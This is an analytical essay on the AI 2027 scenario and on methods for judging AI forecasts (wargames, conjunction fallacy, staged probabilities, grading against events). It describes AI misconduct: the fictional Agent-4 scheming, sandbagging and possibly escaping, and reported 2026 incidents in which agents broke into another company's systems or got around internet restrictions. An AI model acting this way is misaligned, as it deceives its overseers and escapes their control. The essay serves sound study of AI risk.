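The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments. A separate game called Intelligence Rising is one of the best-documented exercises of this kind. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it to let decision-makers test their own assumptions, according to *Intelligence Rising* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that four teams typically play AI companies and governments such as those of the United States and China.

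In one round of such a game, the company team might cut its safety budget to finish a model sooner and tell the American team that the model is safe. The American players can't see the budget, so they have to decide whether to demand an inspection, which might let China catch up. The Chinese players know only that the Americans have gone quiet. A facilitator then decides the results of each team's choices before the next round begins.

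Separate players help because a lone writer knows every character's secrets and can easily write a president who reacts to a danger nobody has told him about. Players with partial information make the mistakes real officials might make, and sometimes think of moves the writer would have missed.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Companies generally ended up in a race, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader. All three patterns have counterparts in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain reassures the president about its models and the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese datacentres. But the games also took very different paths,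 which is a reason not to treat any single path as the forecast.

The results depend on who plays. AI researchers who expect a race may act it out, while a trade negotiator might look for a deal. Players also face no real consequences if their country loses, so they may take risks that a real president would avoid.

The rules matter at least as much. If the first team to build advanced AI wins, teams will race to build it. If every version of the game leads to radically powerful AI, players can't explore what happens when progress stalls. In a game with four teams, voters, courts and shareholders affect events only if the facilitator remembers to include them.

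Harms asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how his exercises ended. These would be useful, but mainly as evidence about the exercises. If 20 of 25 had ended in disaster, for example, the sampling error alone would be about 16 percentage points either way. The results would also share any biases of the people who set the rules and recruited the players, if they were the same people each time.

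### The choices that AI 2027 fixes

A few of the team's choices do most of the work in the plot.

| What the story assumes | What follows from it | If it went the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Other American companies are 3–9 months behind OpenBrain | One company's decision can settle the outcome | If several companies were level, one that stopped would simply lose its place |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 | It can stay close but struggles to overtake | With equal compute, America could not slow down and then regain its lead |
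| China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 | Its leading company is two months behind when the committee votes | A longer gap would make stopping cheaper |
| Alignment fails | Agent-4 secretly works against OpenBrain | Racing would leave a few people with enormous power, but AI would not kill everyone |
| The committee votes 6–4 | The story splits into two endings | Two members changing their minds would reverse the result |

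The 12% is China's total share. DeepCent, the fictional company that leads the Chinese effort, gets almost half of it at first, and nearly all of it once the government has merged the country's AI projects. By August 2027 China's share is 10%, compared with 20% for OpenBrain alone and 70% for all American companies.

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone with enough chips can use to run a copy. They use an insider's login to reach about 25 servers and copy roughly 4% of the three-terabyte file from each, slowly enough to avoid a spike in network traffic. The theft takes less than two hours. Harms doubts that China would use up its spies on this when it can steal research ideas more easily. He also thinks the theft makes little difference, because a Chinese push to nationalise AI could provoke a similar American reaction without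 it.

Extinction depends most on the failure of alignment. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and can reward honesty only where it can check the answers. The failure is harder to notice because in March 2027 OpenBrain lets its models reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers, instead of words. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 16.6 bits of information (log₂ 100,000), and neuralese could convey over 1,000 times as much. The models think better, but people can no longer read their thoughts. The team says that if the AI systems that first automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The decision to use neuralese comes seven months before the vote and may matter more than the vote does.

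The vote also takes place only because OpenBrain happens to catch Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment research, as though it had been deliberately underperforming. The AI 2027 team considers it very plausible that nobody would notice such scheming. If nobody did, there would be no memo, leak or vote, and the story would still reach the race ending.

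How far China trails OpenBrain matters because it is the executives' main argument for carrying on. After a vote to slow down, China's share of compute matters more. OpenBrain's first readable model, Safer-1, speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down five competitors' AI projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. If America and China had started with equal compute, the slowdown might have lost America the race.

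### How much luck the slowdown needs

Harms agrees with most of *AI 2027*, and he thinks 2028 is the most likely year for humanity to lose control of the planet. But he expects a more chaotic world. He doubts that one company will be months ahead, because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results. By August 2027 he imagines AI agents loose on the internet, begging people for money, and at least a blockade of Taiwan. He also expects a public argument about whether AI systems are people, while most officials remain unaware of how fast AI is improving.

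He says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Politicians who have spent their careers managing people would have to conclude that OpenBrain needs a different kind of AI, even though closer supervision would seem the natural answer. Chinese developers would have to fail to overtake OpenBrain while it retrained its models, and opponents of the slowdown would have to not take their work to another country. American politics would have to stay calm through an election.

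The scenario also requires Agent-4 to stay put while a committee decides whether to shut it down. Harms points out that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know about this risk, so he expects it to copy itself elsewhere first. The team answers in a footnote that people might discover an escape, while an AI that stays gets to design its own successor. They concede that they could be wrong, partly because companies in a race might not punish an escape very severely. Staying makes sense only if Agent-4 expects to keep its job, which it loses in the slowdown ending.

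The team also says that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation and that they don't endorse many of the choices in it. This addresses criticism of the ending as a plan, but not Harms's point about likelihood, because the team did present it as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that point. If the best route from October 2027 needs several miracles, people would do better to change course earlier.

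### Whether everyone else's defences stand still

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the leading AI in the story gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's ability to protect themselves stays about where it is today. Yet the same story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He thinks a dozen engineered viruses released in 2030 would be unlikely to kill nearly everyone in a world with medicine that good.

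He roughly estimates that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, devices that immediately tell people they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut spread by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so each case would cause at most one new case, and outbreaks would tend to die out. The calculation assumes that these measures are in use almost everywhere and that each works as well in combination as alone.

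Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software companies could use AI to find bugs in their programs before release, and a person's own AI could check what a more capable AI tells them. He thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position, though he doesn't claim that people would win a war against a superintelligence.

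Buterin also says that this protection would work only if the leading AI does not control every police force and army, cannot hack all the defences at once, and does not persuade people that they need none. In the race ending, these conditions fail well before 2030. The AI has captured governments and the media, and the American and Chinese systems have merged into one. No independent group has a strong AI to design the filters and sensors. Buterin's argument is therefore a weaker objection to the final attack than to the scenario's earlier assumption that nobody else has a comparable AI when it matters.

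A second-best AI's value depends on how fast AI is improving. If research runs at 50 times its normal speed, as it does in the story's September 2027, a three-month lead equals over 12 years of ordinary algorithmic progress, and the second-best AI might be almost useless as a defender. At twice the normal speed, the same lead equals six months. Buterin's advice to spread AI widely, and not to help one country get far ahead, makes most sense if progress stays closer to twice the normal speed.

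### Whom the story favours

The blogger SE Gyges criticises the story for serving the interests of AI companies. OpenBrain looks a lot like OpenAI, where Kokotajlo used to work, and in the slowdown ending the government closes OpenBrain's competitors and lets it absorb their chips and staff. SE Gyges reads this as a version of OpenAI's business plan, and argues that tales of imminent, world-changing power help such companies raise money. In the story, only American AI has a chance of turning out safe, so caring about safety becomes the same as wanting America to win.

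*AI 2027* has drawbacks as advertising. In one ending, OpenBrain's AI kills the people who use it, and even in July 2027, before anything has gone badly wrong, 60% of Americans disapprove of the company. The team also says it used a fictional company to avoid singling out a real one. But an investor can ignore the ending and still remember the scenario's claim that the leading company will soon be enormously powerful.

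The complaint about how China is portrayed is stronger. DeepCent's AI fails for the same reason as Agent-4, and that reason has nothing to do with nationality. A company that fears falling behind picks whichever safety method sets it back least. The writers still chose to keep China behind throughout and to give only the American side a second chance.

### Whether a scenario can change what it predicts

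At least one person with power over the outcome, Vice-President JD Vance, has read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in an interview whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

SE Gyges thinks this shows that the story worked as a call to race rather than as a warning. Other readers thought it was a remarkable success that a vice-president didn't rule out a pause, given that Washington had viewed new technology as a contest with China for over a decade. The interview can't settle which view is right, because nobody knows what Vance would have answered if he hadn't read the story.

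A prediction that governments will race could help bring that race about. Suppose a government values a joint pause at 10 points, pausing alone at minus 10, and racing at zero whatever its rival does. It should pause only if it thinks the rival has a better than 50% chance of pausing too. If a popular story lowers that estimate from 60% to 40%, the government will race, even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed.

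A scenario can also prevent the events it describes. If it frightens a government into acting in time, the prediction won't come true, and critics may later count it as a mistake. Harms thinks forecasters should still say what they believe. He finds the race ending far more realistic than the slowdown, but says writers shouldn't treat a race as inevitable or binding agreements as impossible. He thinks people can abandon the race only once it is common knowledge that racing is a bad strategy, and that documents like *AI 2027* help create that common knowledge.

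### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* puts the decisive choice earlier, before AI research has run out of control. In 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend the deal but treat its later effects as predictions. They want other people to test policies the same way, using a method they call scenario scrutiny. A policy's advocate has to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds, and may find that she can't.

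Scott Alexander explains the premise in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America makes only good decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when cheating pays. China agrees to the deal partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. The agreement then works in several steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
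2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of large datacentres. The team estimates that they would find 98.5%.
3. They move these chips to licensed datacentres that inspectors from the other side can monitor. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.
4. Both countries raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s when it reaches that of the best human experts.
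5. They use those systems, inside closely guarded datacentres, to work out how to align more powerful ones.

The plan also makes AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This comes close to what Buterin asked for, since no AI gets far ahead of the others.

The hidden 1.5% of chips sets one of the plan's deadlines. The team calculates that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion if it secretly kept them all. Their share of the total would shrink as legal datacentres grew, to about 0.15% if legal compute grew tenfold. But algorithms improve too, and each improvement lets a cheater do more with the same chips. Treaties also break down. Alexander notes that the START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The plan therefore aims to finish within a decade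 or so.

Semafor wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed. When its reporter asked whether a more optimistic message might sell better, Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion. He hoped more politically skilled people would turn it into something compelling.

A reader's comment on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues makes the objection more specific. The reader says the scenario requires American politicians to believe, by about 2028, that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy can't be separated from policy on China. The reader doubts that presidential candidates think this way, and asks why they would leave such a technology in private hands if they did. The reader argues that taking over the companies would be simpler to explain to angry voters, and that the government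 could use the Defense Production Act to do it.

A recommendation can be a good idea even if it is unlikely to happen. The team compares Plan A with four other ways America could respond, and asks critics to judge it against real alternatives. The reader's objection is harder to dismiss because it concerns what people would do once they shared the team's beliefs. A government frightened enough to let Chinese inspectors into American datacentres might well be frightened enough to seize the datacentres first, and the scenario would then unfold differently.

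### The pauses of 2026

In *AI 2027*, the leading company keeps going until outsiders intervene. Events in 2026 gave some evidence on whether real companies behave that way.

OpenAI stopped work several times. In July, during a security test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,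 which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

A company determined to race regardless of the consequences would not have done this. However, OpenAI reacted to incidents that had already happened, whereas the fictional committee has only circumstantial evidence. OpenAI also began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between two of the pauses. And stopping still meant losing fairly little progress. When research runs at twice its normal speed, a company that pauses for two weeks loses about four weeks of ordinary progress. At the 50-fold speed of the story, it would lose almost two years of progress.

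Anthropic moved both away from and toward restraint. In February it dropped its promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). OpenBrain's executives make nearly the same argument when they point out that DeepCent is two months behind. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

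The companies seem willing to slow down together but reluctant to do so alone, so someone else would have to organise a slowdown. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help plan one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). President Trump has refused to organise one. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The accord he signed with six technology companies on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

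His position is close to that of the fictional president, who nods when OpenBrain asks why it should stop while it is winning. But in the same month, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Plan A would require them to let each other's inspectors into their datacentres.

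## Putting a probability on the whole sequence

A scenario writer can give every stage a date and a cause without knowing how likely the whole sequence is. People can overestimate that probability because a detailed story feels plausible, or underestimate it by multiplying a long list of cautious estimates.

### Why detail persuades

A combination of events can't be more probable than any one of the events in it. If there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, the chance of rain and a cancelled train is at most 30%. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge a combination to be more probable than one of its parts, and called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

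In their best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

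Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. They gave another group the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the combination as more likely. Training helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake with the original wording.

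In April 1982 they also asked 245 students to forecast events in the following year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. Others estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

That July they repeated the test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

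| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Added event | Estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

Each forecaster saw only one version of a question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that nobody could therefore have taken the short version to mean a diplomatic break without an invasion.

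The forecasters' answers are partly reasonable, because someone who can't think why the superpowers would break off relations gives that event a very low probability, and the invasion supplies a reason. But a forecaster who learns something from the longer version should raise her estimate for the shorter one too. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned against relying on them to judge how probable it is. They designed their problems to provoke the error, so their percentages don't show how often analysts make it in ordinary work.

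*AI 2027* gives readers many chances to commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of it. The claim "people lose control of AI by 2030" becomes easier to believe when it is expanded to "China steals an AI model, a company lets its next model reason in a form nobody can read, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using a suspect system, and people lose control of AI by 2030", because the longer version explains how the loss of control happens. But the longer version is less probable, because people could lose control without the other three events.

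### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares the story's appeal to the Linda problem. He shares the team's worry that the world is unprepared for superintelligence, but calls the story a work of fiction. His main complaint about its method is that the team describes one vivid path without giving probabilities for its steps or for the alternatives.

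He supposes that the story needs eight independent events, each with a 5% chance. Independent means that one event happening doesn't change the chance of the others. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. He concludes that the story's bleak ending, in which human-like creatures bred by the AI have replaced people, has a chance "indistinguishable from zero" of happening within a decade.

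The criticism is partly right. The team published probability distributions for the technical milestones, in which titotal found problems, but the story has no probabilities for the theft, the vote or the path as a whole. Marcus's calculation is much weaker than his complaint, because the result depends almost entirely on the 5%, a figure he made up and considered generous.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight, if independent |
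|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000000004% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Marcus also treats late steps and steps that never happen alike. He says that a late step delays the whole timeline and that a missing step makes the whole scenario fail. But a delay may change only the date, and a missing step matters only if the ending depends on it. Marcus wants a probability for "neuralese", the unreadable reasoning in the story, for example, but an AI could deceive its developers without it. Max Harms thought the story would go much the same way without the Chinese theft.

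One of the steps Marcus considered unlikely was that AI agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that by October 2026 AI was speeding up research considerably. Once a step has happened, even late, a forecaster can multiply only the probabilities of the remaining steps.

### What the team's reply covers

The team replies to such criticism that *AI 2027* shows only "one of many possible futures", and that its title gives the most likely year (the mode), not the median. The two can be a year or two apart for a single date, and much further apart for a story with several stages.

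Suppose the gap between two stages has a 40% chance of lasting one year, a 25% chance of lasting two and a 35% chance of lasting five. The mode is one year, but the median is two.

A writer who puts three of these gaps in a row and chooses the most likely length for each will tell a story that lasts three years. If the gaps are independent, the chance of finishing that soon is only 6.4% (0.4³), and the median for all three together is eight years.

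*AI 2027* avoids the worst of this. The team set the first milestone in the year it considered most likely, but says the pace of progress during 2027 was "roughly our median guess". The scenario still moves faster than one that uses the median length for every stage.

The point about many possible futures is fair. Any account this detailed will have a tiny probability, even if it is right about everything important. The actual history of the past five years would have looked extremely unlikely to anyone who read it in advance. But if the story isn't meant to predict the exact path, readers need a separate estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI by some date, whatever the route. The story gives neither that estimate nor the probability of each of its two endings.

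### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, who had warned about the details futurists add to their forecasts, also described the opposite mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster breaks an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them, so the event looks almost impossible. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because people forget to update the probability of each step on the success of the earlier ones, hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, and overlook other ways of reaching the same result.

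His main example is Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, including closer scrutiny from the press, the first state votes and the count of delegates. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or 1.6% for all six, which he rounded to 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

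Multiplication is the right method if the forecaster asks the right question at each step. For three steps, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The third term is the chance of C in a world where A and B have already happened. A candidate who has survived months of scrutiny and won early states is stronger than he seemed in August. If Silver had given Trump 50% at the first stage, then 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% as he survived each one, the product would have been 14%.

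That is close to what Silver later thought he should have said. In May 2016 he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate" (quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter post). His estimate had risen to only 12% or 13% by late January, just before voting began, according to Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016).

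The stages may not have been the main problem. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argues that clear signs in the data had pointed to Trump for a long time, and that Silver went beyond the data and acted like a pundit. A forecaster who ignores the polls can get a bad answer with or without stages. One election also can't settle which estimate was best, though Trump's win favours a 12% forecast over a 2% one, because it was about six times as likely under the first.

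Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that he had wanted it to work, and that he had decided how high the probability needed to be for him to sign up before calculating it. He still thinks stages are useful for large, uncertain questions because they make forecasters think through each step, which helps them avoid the planning fallacy.

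*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post on estimating the chance of an AI takeover, goes further than Yudkowsky's examples and claims that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers. Its author was 75% confident that the post was largely correct. Yudkowsky's two examples can't establish a general bias, since he chose them to illustrate the mistake. Laboratory evidence suggests that people's estimates tend to be too high when they judge a combination as a whole. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier studies in which people generally gave combinations a higher probability than their own estimates for the parts implied. If a forecaster's overall guess is 40% and her stages multiply to 5%, either number could be wrong.

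### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known staged estimate of catastrophe from AI is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He split the question into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

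| Premise | Estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
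| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the total to 5%. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small changes to the estimates for each premise can produce an increase that large. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and raising the last to 100% gives a total of almost 13%.

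Reviewers of the report gave totals that varied far more widely, from well under 0.001% to above 75%. Nate Soares of MIRI gave the highest, and Kokotajlo's was also above 50%. Multiplication can turn moderate disagreements into much larger ones. Someone who gives all six premises 90% gets a total of 53%, while someone who gives them all 30% gets 0.07%, more than 700 times less. The totals are therefore a poor summary of the reviewers' views. The probabilities for the separate premises are more useful, because they show whether two people disagree about when powerful AI will be possible or about whether anyone could stop it.

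Carlsmith avoided the simplest form of the multiple-stage fallacy by making each estimate conditional on the earlier premises being true. This is hard to do because, for the fifth premise, he had to imagine a world where AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, and ask how people would respond and how capable the AI must be to have done it.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose a scenario has seven steps and each has an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all seven is 0.8⁷, or 21%.

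The stages of an AI scenario are unlikely to be independent, because the same facts affect several of them. For instance, if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company could move quickly from the automated coder to the automated researcher and then to superintelligence, but it could struggle at every stage if the speedup is small.

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In the easy world, each of the seven steps has a 97% chance, and in the hard world each has a 60% chance.

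- In the easy world, the chance of all seven steps is 0.97⁷, or 81%.
- In the hard world, it is 0.6⁷, or 3%.
- The average of the two is 42%.

If she looks at each step separately, her estimate for each is 78.5%, halfway between 97% and 60%. Multiplying the seven estimates together gives 18%, which is less than half the correct probability for the whole sequence, even though each estimate is correct on its own.

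Her overall probability was too low because it ignored the evidence each success gives about which world she is in. Before the first step, she thinks the two worlds are equally likely. If the first step succeeds, the chance that she is in the easy world rises to 62%, so her estimate for the second step should rise from 78.5% to 83%. After six successes, the chance that she is in the easy world is 95%, and her estimate for the seventh step should also be 95%. Multiplying the estimates for all seven steps gives the correct 42%.

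One step can also make a later one less likely. If an AI system does something alarming at the third stage, governments may intervene before the fifth. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems. When steps are related in this way, multiplying separate estimates gives a total that is too high. A list of stages doesn't show which of these effects is stronger, so a forecaster has to judge that herself.

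### Several routes to the same end

People could lose control of AI through a conspiracy like the one in *AI 2027*, through decades of gradual delegation, or after a small group uses obedient AI to seize power and later loses control of it. If these routes have chances of 10%, 15% and 10% and are independent, the chance of at least one happening is 31%. If no two can happen together, it is 35%. If they can only happen all together, it is at most 10%. That conflicts with the 15% for the second route, so a forecaster who believed this would have to change her estimates.

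A sceptic who shows that one route is unlikely has therefore answered only part of the argument. However, counting routes can mislead as easily as counting steps. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, describes the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a writer lists many ways for something to happen and gives each a small probability that is slightly too high. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one happens. If the true figure for each is 2%, that chance falls to 18%, yet few readers would argue over the difference between 2% and 5%.

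The estimate can depend on which outcome is broken into steps. Carlsmith listed the steps needed for a catastrophe, whereas Soares has argued that it is a good outcome that needs many things to go right, such as careful companies, a working method of alignment and governments that act in time. With seven such requirements at 80% each, the chance of a good outcome is 21%, the same as for the seven-step scenario above. A forecaster who does both calculations should get probabilities that add up to 100%, so if they add up to 42%, as these do, she has underestimated at least one of them.

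### Several scenarios and no probabilities

Scenario planners have usually avoided these problems by not giving probabilities. Herman Kahn, an American strategist, wrote scenarios at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s to make officials think through how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell, where his team wrote several scenarios for the same future period. One from the early 1970s described oil producers restricting supply and prices rising steeply. When this happened in 1973, Shell's managers had already considered how to respond.

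Wack tried to separate what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. If heavy rain falls at the upper end of the Ganges, he explained, people can predict that floods will follow downstream within days. The uncertain developments went into the scenarios, which differed from one another so that managers could test a plan against each. The oil shock is a good example of how this can prepare a company, but it is weak evidence that Shell's team could predict events, because the team had also written scenarios in which the shock didn't come.

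CFG, whose scenarios for policymakers draw on Shell's and on those used in climate research, considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it. It wanted readers to take each future seriously and examine the decisions that could lead to it. Leaving out likelihoods also makes it easier to add possibilities. CFG first assumed that an arms race between America and China would end in acute conflict. When outside experts suggested that the two countries might instead settle into a long rivalry, CFG added a second ending without having to decide which was more likely.

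A set of scenarios like this is very useful for testing whether a ministry's plans would survive very different futures, but less useful for deciding how much to spend. Suppose a €1 billion programme would prevent €50 billion of harm, but only in one of five scenarios. The programme is worth the money if that scenario has more than a 2% chance. Without a probability, an official might implicitly assume 20% for each scenario, or pick whichever one she finds most vivid.

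Climate researchers published a set of pathways for future emissions without probabilities, and many later studies treated the highest one as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that the highest pathway had become increasingly implausible.

Forecasters can combine the two practices by writing several scenarios first and then estimating probabilities for broad groups of futures instead of exact paths. One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggests that people make fewer errors when they estimate counts instead of percentages. Students estimated what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be larger than the first, but 65% of the students made it larger. Only 25% made this error when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% when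 they also had to say how many of the 100 were over 55.

A forecaster could do the same with 100 imagined futures. She might say that AI automates coding by 2030 in 60 of them, that automated research soon follows in 40 of those 60, and that people lose control in 15 of those 40. Then she can count how many of the remaining 60 futures, where automated research did not soon follow, have people losing control some other way. If she counts 5, her total is 20%, and a quarter of it comes from futures that her main story left out.

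## Checking a scenario against events

Counting correct and incorrect predictions can hide how useful a scenario is. Suppose a scenario gets every event right and in the right order, but everything takes twice as long as predicted. All its dates would be wrong, yet doubling the predicted time to each event would give an excellent forecast. It is more useful to measure how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, and to judge claims without numbers separately.

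### From dates to a pace

The AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes its four-step method, in which forecasters write down a concrete path, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and how fast, then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

For a single claim, the calculation is:

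pace = time the scenario takes to reach a level / time it really takes

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. It predicted valuations of $500 billion by June. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months instead of two, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

The same ratio can be used to adjust the story's later dates. In the story, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence spans 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. The team estimated that, overall, events were moving at 65% of the predicted pace. Dividing by 0.65 turns 21 months into 32 and 32 months into 49, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

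This assumes that one ratio applies to every stage. The team expected growth in training compute and researcher numbers to slow, and when it allowed for this, its model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. The ratio could also overstate the delay. If slow datacentre construction delays the automated coder by a year, the next stage need not take longer than in the story, because its length depends mainly on how much the coder speeds up research.

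### The grades for 2025

| Measure | What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | The path of a typical model run with a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
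| AI's speedup of software research | Rising through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the team had thought it already was at the start |
| Compute | Rapid growth, including larger training runs | Mostly on pace, but perhaps no run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 |

The 65% depends on how the team combined the results. The team averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting the 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about compute. The team gave compute less weight because it is more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of compute than about how much compute companies will have. That reason is sensible, but at 84% the takeoff would end in mid-2028 instead of mid-2029.

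In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who did the grading, added a note that preliminary analysis of newer data put the pace at about 75%. That moves the takeoff to between August 2027 and late 2028.

#### Who grades, and with what

Authors who grade their own scenario have to decide what they predicted as well as what happened. Progress in time horizons was 0.66 times as fast as the team's faulty graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as predicted by the model the graph was meant to illustrate. The grading includes both figures, but a reader who saw only one would not know how much the result depends on which prediction is used.

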